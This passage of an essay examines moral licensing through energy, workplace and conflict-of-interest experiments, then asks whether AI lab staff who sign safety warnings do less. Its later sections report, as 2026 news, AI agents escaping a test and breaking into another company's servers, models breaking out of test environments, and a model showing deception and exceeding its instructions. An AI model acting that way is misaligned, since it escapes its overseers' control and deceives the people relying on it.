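| Bonan, Italy | 108,980 | −1.4% | −0.5% |
| Kažukauskas, Sweden | 425 | None | None |
| Goette and Lim, Singapore | 2,210 rooms | −15.9% | None (air-conditioning only) |

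A household that runs its washing machine less often saves both water and electricity, so a drop in both isn't necessarily a sign of moral consistency. Jessoe and her colleagues estimated that such links between appliances explained about a quarter of the fall in electricity use. These links could also hide some licensing. The Singapore trial mostly avoids the problem, because showering and air-conditioning use are largely unrelated in a hot climate.

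Goette and Lim fitted some bathrooms with shower heads that changed from green to red as a person used more water. Residents didn't know they were in an experiment. The shower heads cut water use by 15.9%, far more than the flyers had in Massachusetts, so residents had more reason to feel they had done their share. Yet their air-conditioning use did not increase, and the sample was large enough to estimate this precisely.

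Even if licensing is common, it might not have appeared in Singapore because residents paid for air-conditioning by the minute, so indulging themselves would have cost money. Someone who turns off the shower because a light is blinking red also may not feel virtuous about it. Goette and Lim did find one pattern that they considered consistent with licensing. Posters that ranked other bathrooms by water use had less effect in the bathrooms that ranked well. But residents who learn that they already use less water than their neighbours may see no need to cut back further.

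In the Swedish trial, Kažukauskas and colleagues spent a year showing the tenants of 100 apartments how their electricity use compared with that of others. The tenants' electricity use fell by 5.6% and their hot water use by 9.9%. Heating was included in the rent, so they could have rewarded themselves with a warmer home at no extra cost, but their heating energy use also fell slightly, by 0.9%. The trial was not fully randomized. The treated apartments were all in one group of buildings and the control apartments in three others, so other events in one area could have affected the results.

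### Good and bad deeds on the same day

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) looked for licensing in a much wider range of conduct. They signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 reports, 3,828 described a moral or immoral event.

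People who had done a good deed earlier in the day were about 5% less likely than average to report another one later and about 4% more likely to report doing something bad, according to Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality*. The magazine did not specify whether these figures were percentage points or proportional changes. Receiving a good deed had a larger effect, raising the chance of doing good later by about 11%.

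These people were not randomly assigned to do good deeds. But kind people presumably do more good and less harm throughout the day, and this would tend to hide licensing, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss.

A more serious problem is that people chose what to tell the researchers. Someone who has already reported helping a stranger may find it easier to admit that she later lied to her boss. The good deed would then have made her more candid without changing how she behaved. People may also have left out some favors because reporting one after another seemed repetitive. The household trials avoid this problem because meters recorded what people used.

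### Taking credit for an employer's good works

A person might also feel licensed by other people's good deeds. If an engineer's company gives money to schools or employs a large team to make its products safer, she may feel that she shares in that good work. According to the moral credits account, that feeling could offset the harm she thinks her own project does. According to the credentials account, the company's record could make her project look innocent, because a company that does so much good seems unlikely to be doing something terrible. Either way, she would not have to sign or say anything to feel licensed. This kind of licence would also give her a reason to stay, because she would lose her share in the good work if she resigned.

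List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested whether an employer's charitable giving leads workers to behave worse. They hired more than 1,500 people online and told some that the firm was giving to charity. The number of workers who shirked their main duties was 24% higher when the firm gave to charity.

The wording of the announcement may matter. In a 2017 draft of the paper, the firm promised a donation to UNICEF's education programs equal to a percentage of its wage bill. Only some workers were told that the donation was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the main results were statistically significant only with this phrase. We would expect this if licensing requires workers to feel that the good deed is partly theirs. However,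 one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two wordings had different effects. Workers may also have shirked for another reason, such as annoyance that the firm was giving away money it could have paid them.

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their own experiment. They hired 697 online workers to make five market-research calls each for an eyewear company. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, and others that customers got a second pair free. The researchers secretly owned all five phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they could check every claim. More than 60% of workers misreported something. But those who had read about the children falsely reported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five, after adjusting for differences such as sex and income. The message did not reduce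 false claims for bonuses.

Burbano and Chiles also tested the idea that workers take credit for their employer's good works. In a survey of about 200 full-time employees who imagined doing the same job, the message about donated glasses did not make them more likely to agree that they were "doing good" by working there. It made them feel worse about lying to the employer if they believed the company was doing good. People who did not believe this said they would be more likely to misreport. This suggests that workers who think their employer's charity is a marketing trick may treat the employer worse because of it.

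In their main experiment, Burbano and Chiles also found that workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more than those who did not. The researchers considered this consistent with moral licensing, but they asked about volunteering only after the workers had reported their calls. The association could therefore have arisen because workers who had lied about their calls then lied about volunteering too, perhaps to feel or look better.

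In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022), Burbano and Chiles ran a later experiment with a different task and again found that messages about a firm's social or ethical values reduced misconduct. The messages made little further difference when workers also learned that the firm might monitor them. Burbano and Chiles suggested that the threat of monitoring made workers feel less trusted and so less inclined to share the firm's values. These results still contrast with List and Momeni's, although the experiments used different tasks and wording.

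In all these experiments, the victim of the misconduct was the employer, but critics accuse AI staff of harming the public by doing their jobs well. If a company's good works make an engineer more loyal, she may be less likely to cheat the company and more likely to keep building a system she considers dangerous. Those critics would think she was behaving worse, even though Burbano and Chiles would count her as better behaved.

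### The coin-jar experiment

Doctors, brokers and other advisers sometimes profit from advice that is bad for their clients. A common remedy is to make them disclose the conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The estimators had to guess the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. In each round, each adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote down their guesses.

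Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. For some of these advisers, but not others, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. All advisers also privately wrote down what they thought the jar was worth, and earned up to $2 for accuracy. The gap between this figure and the suggestion shows how much they knowingly exaggerated. The researchers paid everyone a fixed $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

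| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no note | Adviser gains from high guesses, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

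Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the conflict was disclosed (p < .05). Estimators took some notice of the disclosure but did not lower their guesses enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who were not told of the same conflict, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed significance (p = .052).

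The effect on exaggeration was about d = 0.7, but this is probably an overestimate because each of the two groups had only 21 or 22 advisers. The students tended to underestimate the jars, so advisers who exaggerated without a note sometimes moved their estimators closer to the truth by accident. This is why those estimators earned nearly as much as the ones with honest advisers.

The team ran a second experiment with 261 people to avoid this problem. Advisers now suggested prices for four local houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. They kept the same estimator throughout and copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated prices by an average of $31,351 without disclosure and $51,562 with it, a difference of about d = 0.45. Estimators again discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but they still earned less per house than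 estimators who received no disclosure ($0.87 against $1.37, p < .05).

### Why disclosure might make advice worse

Cain and his co-authors proposed two explanations. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned about the conflict of interest. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser expects the client to discount the advice and exaggerates more to compensate.

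A simple model shows that strategic exaggeration could produce the result without any change in the adviser's conscience. Suppose an estimator's own guess is e, the adviser suggests a, and the estimator moves a fraction w of the way from his guess towards the suggestion. His final guess is

e + w × (a − e).

An adviser who wants this to equal some target T should therefore suggest

a = e + (T − e) / w.

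Suppose the estimator would guess $14 alone and the adviser wants him to say $20. If she expects him to follow her advice completely (w = 1), she suggests $20. If she expects him to move only 60% of the way toward her suggestion after reading the note (w = 0.6), she suggests $24. These invented numbers give the same $4 increase that the researchers observed.

The estimators' guesses also fit this explanation. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4 but the estimators' guesses by only $1.33, an increase that chance could easily produce (p = .19). The house-price experiment had a similar result. We would expect roughly this if advisers were aiming for the same final guess and allowing for their clients' suspicion. If disclosure had also made advisers willing to mislead people further, the guesses should have risen more clearly, though the groups were too small to rule out that effect.

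Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and presented each as a way disclosure can make advice more biased. The distinction matters for the charge against AI staff because only one mechanism could apply to them. An engineer who warns the public may feel less guilty about her work, but she has no strategic reason to make the system more dangerous to compensate for the warning.

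Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some later experiments found disclosure harmful, while others suggested that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Feedback made no detectable difference in the coin-jar experiment, but participants received it only in the last three rounds. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, advisers also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

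Cain and Banker argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is a reasonable objection to basing rules for doctors on those experiments. But whether disclosure protects clients is a separate question from whether it makes advisers behave worse. If clients ignored everything a dishonest adviser said, disclosure would protect them completely, even if it made the adviser more dishonest.

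### How far the parallel goes

Unlike most evidence about open letters, the coin-jar experiment compares people who disclosed a conflict of interest with people who had the same conflict but did not disclose it, so it shows how disclosure changed what they did next. The conduct it measured also cost another person real money.

But the advisers did not choose to disclose anything. The researchers printed the note for them in the first experiment and dictated it in the second. An adviser therefore had little reason to feel proud of her honesty, and the note may not have relieved her guilt the way a voluntary confession might. It was also a partial admission, since it revealed how she was paid but not that her advice was inflated.

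Disclosure may also be a better excuse for an adviser than for an engineer. An estimator who reads the adviser's note can protect himself by ignoring her advice, so she can tell herself that the rest is up to him. Ignoring an AI system doesn't protect members of the public who read that it could kill millions. An engineer might still feel that she has passed the responsibility to governments, which could act on her warning, but that would be closer to believing that someone else is already dealing with the problem.

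The most important difference is that the advisers could not refuse the job. They decided only how much to exaggerate, and nobody offered them honest work at lower pay. Disclosure might make people do a compromised job less scrupulously without making them less willing to leave it. Researchers could test this by letting a random half of the advisers disclose their conflict of interest to clients, then offering every adviser a lower-paid job without one.

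## What AI staff have said and done about the dangers of their work

AI staff can leave their jobs, unlike the student advisers in the experiments by Cain and his co-authors. Some have left, but far more have signed statements. The charge against AI staff applies to those who signed but would otherwise have done something harder, so it matters how much each person gave up by signing or leaving.

### Signatures and public statements

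In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Signing did not commit them to any action, and employees at their companies were unlikely to get into trouble for signing a statement their chief executive had also signed.

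In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that the resulting systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow this down deliberately. Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so many of the employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses.

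Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause now. They reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who believes this can consistently sign and go back to work, because she wants everyone to slow down and expects slowing down by herself to do little good.

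Some of the 76 people who added personal comments went further than the shared text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that surviving it would require people to coordinate a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

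The company leaders themselves have called for a slowdown. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow development and put more effort into safety. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

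Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argued that the leaders had illegally agreed to compete less, which would make subscriptions worth less. They cited the July statement as an early sign of the agreement. They did not object to a company choosing to slow down on its own.

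Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or new laws before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

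The leaders' statements therefore carried some legal and political risk, although they took little effort to make. The plaintiffs also assumed that the statements would change what the companies did. Critics of token support doubt this, and the lawsuit is not evidence that any of the companies slowed down.

### Refusals and resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI's exit agreement required departing staff to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares, by his account, made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released former staff from the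 promise.

Kokotajlo's refusal cost him far less than he had expected. But the loss he expected is the better measure of his commitment, because he had to decide before he knew that OpenAI would back down.

People who resign don't always make this kind of sacrifice or give up the work. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and started a company that now competes with it. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products. He joined Anthropic within weeks and signed the July 2026 statement as one of its employees. A critic who thinks nobody should build these systems would say that Leike and the founders only changed employers. They could answer that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, and that working there may do more good than leaving the industry.

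Jacob Coxon left the industry after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announcing his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also said that they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt"; some skeptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful.

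Coxon gave up a job at a company that was preparing to go public, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Even a resignation can bring rewards, since someone who wants to influence the debate may improve their reputation more by resigning publicly than by staying.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed at the company, although his view of the danger was similar to that of Coxon, who left. A person in his position may think that a company without a plan needs people to work on one. But saying in public, under his own name, that Anthropic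 had no plan carried more risk than adding a name to a list that the chief executive had signed.

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon's posts may have prompted it, and The Times of Israel reported the two events together in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But Amodei had signed the July statement weeks earlier, and several recent incidents had already raised concern about AI systems escaping control, so it is unclear how much Coxon's resignation changed.

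### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

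Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

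Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about information because they thought safety required it, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the investigation's findings.

It is also unclear how much the three were willing to sacrifice. They lost their jobs, but unlike Kokotajlo, they may not have known they were risking them. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. If they were right, speaking up at OpenAI now takes more courage, so an employee's objection is stronger evidence that she means it.

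### Decisions by the companies

Safety staff can also influence what their employers do. On September 28, eleven days before it confirmed the firings, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

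Withholding a finished product costs a company money, so OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was more than a display of concern. It may also have been partly good business, since customers might have abandoned a model that deceived them. Still, the decision is evidence for the claim by some staff that they can do some good from inside, because testing by OpenAI's own researchers kept the model off the market.

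The companies have made other, more limited changes. After models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, each company paused some of its tests while it added monitoring and other protections. In late September, after another escape, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported. These steps were responses to particular incidents, and none included a promise to stop building more capable systems.

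### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics think that safety researchers themselves are part of the problem. In online discussions among people who work on AI safety, they call this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies use a few green projects to look environmentally friendly. One participant defined it as safety research distorted by an employer's financial and reputational interests. The researcher may make mistakes that happen to suit the company, or choose projects that the company's interests explain better than a neutral concern about risk does.

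On this definition, a safetywasher doesn't have to be insincere. She may believe in her work and not know that her employer's interests have influenced it. Another participant compared her to a scientist who makes a tobacco company look respectable by doing safety research for it. He thought she was still morally responsible, even if she had convinced herself that her work was fine. Others objected that blame makes people defensive, and that it would be more useful to show researchers what effect their work was having.

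Safetywashing is a different charge from moral licensing. A safetywasher makes the public or the government less worried than they should be, whatever effect the work has on her conscience. Suppose Ruth's research lets her company tell politicians that it has everything under control. She has helped it avoid regulation, although she feels no better about herself and would never have resigned. The charge is wrong if the company's reassurances are true, so it depends on how dangerous the systems are and how much the research helps.

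Some critics therefore want safety staff to say publicly that development should stop. One of them distinguished this from a warning that AI carries serious risks, which can sound similar but which politicians may expect from any responsible company. In the stronger message, an employee says that governments should shut down every AI company, including her own, and that she does the work only because others will do it anyway. If politicians never hear that, the critic argued, they may conclude that the people who know most about the technology don't really think it's an emergency.

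The July 2026 statement falls short of this standard because its signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. Amodei's essay comes closer because he called on the industry to slow down now, but he did not call for a shutdown.

### Why staff stay and what they will say

Some employees disagree with the critics about the risk. One person at OpenAI wrote that superintelligent AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought there was only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. He was happy to speed up AI development because he thought it would help people, and he opposed a general pause partly because it would deprive them of those benefits. But he would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence in advance. Someone with these views has little reason to soothe his conscience, though he may be badly wrong about the danger.

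Other employees think the danger is serious but demanding a halt would achieve nothing. A researcher at Google DeepMind argued that a worldwide ban was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably carry it out badly. He expected that if he called for one, either nobody would notice or his colleagues would resent the trouble, and he would lose influence over the company's safety work. He asked critics to consider that he might honestly disagree with them before concluding that his job had corrupted him.

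He also doubted that more than 50 employees of AI companies would publicly call for a complete stop. The 1,171 people who signed the July statement made a much weaker request, so their signatures don't prove him wrong. His opponent argued that even a dozen respected people at one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to call for a stop too.

They disagreed most sharply about interviews. The DeepMind researcher said that companies often insist on approving podcasts before release, and that an employee who embarrasses the company may not be allowed to give another interview. He therefore chose his words carefully, while saying only what he believed. He thought listeners should expect the same of anyone who works for a large company. The critic replied that listeners don't make that allowance, and that when they hear a cheerful expert on AI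 safety, they assume the situation is under control. He thought that a researcher should probably leave and say why if she may speak in public only on condition that she never mentions she would prefer everyone to stop.

Staff also argue that leaving would make things worse, because a company would replace a worried researcher with someone slightly less skilled and much less worried. One defender of staying guessed that if many worried people left, AI development might slow by 1% while the field's awareness of the risks fell by 10%. On this view, the companies would also have disclosed less about the recent escapes if earlier critics had persuaded every cautious person to quit.

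These figures are guesses, and people could use the argument to excuse almost any job that someone worse would otherwise take. It also leaves out what a person can do after leaving. One critic thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. But others may not be able to repeat his success, because a tenth resignation attracts less attention than the first. The argument for staying is stronger for someone who changes decisions, as the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra did, than for someone whose warnings nobody acts on.

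An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable gave an unusually explicit account of this choice. He considered the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a moratorium of several decades would be an improvement. He counted any speeding up of AI as a downside of his work, but still believed the work probably did more good than harm because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence. If large numbers of people at other companies had felt as he did, he would probably have quit. He stayed because he didn't expect them to act on their views.

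Such a person might need to know what others would do before acting. Schulman hoped that the July statement would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, so that everyone would know that everyone else knew it. A list of signatures could therefore make personal sacrifice more likely. But the signatories did not say that they would quit if enough others did, which is what the Anthropic employee would have needed to hear.

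### Pledges for people who stay

Gao proposed a pledge for safety staff that would be more demanding than a signature but less demanding than resigning. They would promise not to work on making AI systems more powerful, known as capabilities work. Before taking on any project, even one that their managers called safety work, they would consider whether it did more good than harm, and refuse it if it didn't. They would also acknowledge that capabilities work or fake safety work might be an easier route to promotion and respect, and commit to resisting that temptation. He later added that they should stay in touch with outsiders whose views on safety they respected, so that someone independent could criticize their reasons for staying at their companies.

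A person who kept this pledge would repeatedly have to turn down projects that could advance her career. Gao said he had followed roughly these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI, for example by passing up chances to improve a method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Its developers had presented the method as safety research, but critics say it made chatbots much more useful and so sped up the race between companies.

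The replies show how hard it is to write a good rule for such work. One person thought the pledge was pointless and safety staff should just quit, because they help their companies build more powerful systems whatever they work on. Another thought the pledge was harmful because future safety methods will also make AI more useful, and anyone who avoids them will contribute nothing to safety. A third worried that people who had promised to do only beneficial work would get better at convincing themselves that their work was beneficial. Gao's last condition, regular contact with outside critics, addresses that worry but can't remove it, because people would choose their own critics.

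William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, had published a broader set of rules in August 2024 in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argued that people should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. He also argued that anyone who joins a race to build powerful AI should have a way out and should notice when she can no longer live up to her own principles. These rules would help an employee decide when to stop accepting projects altogether, whereas Gao's pledge would help her decide which ones to accept.

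People in these discussions seldom accuse AI staff of moral licensing by name. One person proposed that employees donate part of their pay to AI safety to offset the harm done by their work on capabilities, and he listed moral licensing among the effects that such a scheme would have to avoid. The scheme could encourage licensing because an employee who plans to offset her work resembles Omar, who cheated because he knew that he could give to charity afterwards.

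When he asked what share of a salary would make up for the harm, one person answered around 100% on average, with wide variation. Others rejected the idea, arguing that some harms are too great to offset with money and that a safety researcher who gives to other safety researchers only increases her bet on the same strategy. Donating to a cause she believes in would also give her another reason to keep earning a high salary and to do whatever the company asked. One person therefore suggested that staff give nearly everything they earned above about $100,000 to a randomly chosen, ineffective charity, so that neither the money nor the good it could do would tempt them to stay.

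## Whether displays of concern replace action among AI staff

We don't know how many of the people who signed a warning would have resigned, refused a project or given up pay if there had been nothing to sign, and no experiment has measured this. But the proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions about which staff would do less after speaking out, and when, so we can work out what we would see if speaking out were replacing action.

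### What each mechanism predicts

If moral credits keep AI staff in their jobs, the good deed doesn't have to concern AI. An engineer who volunteers at a hospice should find it as easy to stay as one who signs an open letter about AI. If both think their work is plainly wrong, the volunteer should find it easier to stay, because fear of looking like a hypocrite would stop the letter from excusing the signer's work. A bigger sacrifice should keep an engineer in the job longer, but the credit should eventually run out. She would then be as likely to leave as anyone else unless she did another good deed.

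Moral credentials should instead change her opinion of the work. After signing, she should rate her project as less harmful than an equally worried colleague who hasn't signed would. Credentials should also ease her conscience only when the work is ambiguous. A method for making AI models follow instructions could improve safety or sales, and having signed might help her believe that it improves safety. But having signed could hardly help her feel innocent about deleting the results of a failed safety test.

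If expressing concern works by relieving guilt, signing a public letter should have no effect on staff who think their work does good, and an honest talk with a friend might relieve as much guilt as signing. The guilt should also build up again as signers continue the same work, so relief would postpone resignations without preventing them. A researcher who counted resignations a month after the letter would therefore find more evidence that signing replaces resigning than one who waited two years.

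On the reputation account, a gesture matters only if other people see it and would have expected more of the person without it. An anonymous signature should therefore have no effect, and a public one should have little if nearly everyone has signed, since readers learn almost nothing about any one signer. The pooled experiments offer little support for this account. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.04 towards licensing when one audience saw both acts and 0.09 towards consistency when two unrelated people seemed to be running the tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

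The belief that enough is being done could also affect people who never signed anything. It depends on the hope that a letter will work, so it should weaken when the letter fails. Staff who expected the July 2026 statement to bring about regulation had reason to doubt that in September, when President Trump rejected calls for regulation. If this belief had been keeping many of them in their jobs, more of them should have left afterwards. But Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and several company leaders called for a slowdown. These events could also have prompted resignations, so a rise that autumn would be hard to interpret.

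If people try to stay consistent with their past actions, signers should go on to do more rather than less, especially if signing was risky and somebody then asks them for a specific next step. In the studies that Ferguson and colleagues pooled, people who did a good deed behaved better afterwards on average (0.16), while people who only imagined one behaved worse (0.17). Signing a letter is a real deed, so this result seems to favor consistency. However, the difference between real and imagined deeds was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for other differences between the studies.

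The prediction also depends on which choice a signer faces, because the pooled experiments showed reliable licensing only for committing wrongs. Declining to resign looks most like failing to do a good deed, so signing should make little difference to it. Agreeing to shorten a safety test is a wrong, and if 20% of engineers would normally agree to it, the uncorrected effect of 0.25 would raise that share to about 28%. The estimates corrected for publication bias would leave it almost unchanged.

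A critic who thinks each day's work on such a system is wrong would expect licensing to have the same effect on staying in the job. On the more common view of resignation, however, any licensing among AI staff is more likely to affect how they do their jobs than whether they keep them, so critics who count resignations may miss it.

### What a list of signatures leaves out

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees and 300 of them sign a public warning. Over the next year, 6 of the signers (2%) and 7 of the 700 who didn't sign (1%) resign in protest. The company's critics complain that 294 people signed and stayed, and its defenders reply that signers were twice as likely as non-signers to resign in protest.

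Neither side can prove its case with these figures, because both would need to know how many of the 300 would have resigned if nobody had written the letter.

| Signers who would have resigned without the letter | Signers who did resign | Effect of the letter on signers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | It halved their resignations |
| 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) | None overall |
| 3 (1%) | 6 (2%) | It doubled their resignations |

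The signers probably cared more about the danger than their colleagues did before anyone wrote the letter, so 4% of them could plausibly have resigned without it. The gap between signers and non-signers could also be due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to resign, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

The letter could also have pushed people in both directions. In the case where 12 people would have resigned without the letter and 6 resigned with it, perhaps 2 would have left either way, 10 stayed because signing eased their discomfort, as it did for Ines, and 4 left because signing made them feel committed. We could ask those 4 what changed their minds. The 10 would be harder to identify, because the 294 signers who stayed also include Ruth, who never thought of leaving, and Martin, who didn't mean what he signed.

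Comparing resignations before and after a letter doesn't show whether the letter kept people from quitting, because the same event can cause both the letter and the resignations. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) noted that the July 2026 statement followed an extensive security incident at OpenAI. Such an incident might lead some people to sign and others to quit. Resignations would then rise after the letter even if it had kept several people from quitting.

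Outsiders also see only some of the sacrifices that AI staff make. An engineer who turns down a promotion or refuses a project may lose more than one who moves to another well-paid job, but she is unlikely to announce it.

### Other reasons for staying

Suppose we could establish that signers do less than their words seem to demand. Substitution would still be only one possible explanation.

Some staff believe they do more good by staying. In the online discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% and still argued against quitting. They made the common argument that a replacement would care less about the danger, and they hoped that worried staff might one day persuade their bosses to pause. This may be a bad argument, but someone who accepts it can be terrified of AI and keep working on it without needing a gesture to ease their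 conscience.

Others see less danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, while academics and engineers averaged more than 3. Yet 77% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. An engineer who thinks the risks are overstated, but that researchers should still be concerned about them, could sincerely sign a moderate warning and see no reason to resign.

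Pay and career incentives could produce the same behavior. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that people who develop AI agents were motivated to deal with risks that threatened their product's success, but less motivated when a risk competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be somebody else's responsibility.

Many staff also own shares in their employer. In a reply to the essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares didn't affect their decisions much. They had seriously considered irrevocably committing all their shares to donations, mainly to show others that at least one employee was free of the bias that shares can create. The employee may be right about their own decisions, but it is hard for someone who owns shares to know what they would have decided without them.

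Selection can make a workforce look complacent even if nobody's conscience has changed. People who find the risk unacceptable are less likely to join an AI company and more likely to leave it early. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recalled a discussion at OpenAI about whether the company might release systems in its highest risk category. He wrote that many or all of those who spoke up against doing so had since left. If the people most willing to act have already gone, those who remain will do less after signing the next letter, whether or not signing affects them.

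These explanations can overlap with licensing. If signing gave an engineer moral credentials, those credentials could have lowered her estimate of the risk. To find out, we would need to know her estimate before she signed.

### A test with AI staff

Researchers could separate substitution from these other explanations by randomly assigning who expresses concern. They could recruit employees who are privately worried about their work and invite half to say so in a published statement. The other half would write about something neutral and hold back any statement until the study ended. The researchers would then offer everyone the same costly opportunity, such as a transfer to a lower-paid job in safety research. Pay, risk estimates and beliefs about staying would be about the same in both groups, so they couldn't explain a difference in how many people accepted.

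Suppose that 10% of the neutral group would take it and that publishing a statement lowers this to 7%. For a yes-or-no choice, the earlier rule for sample sizes becomes

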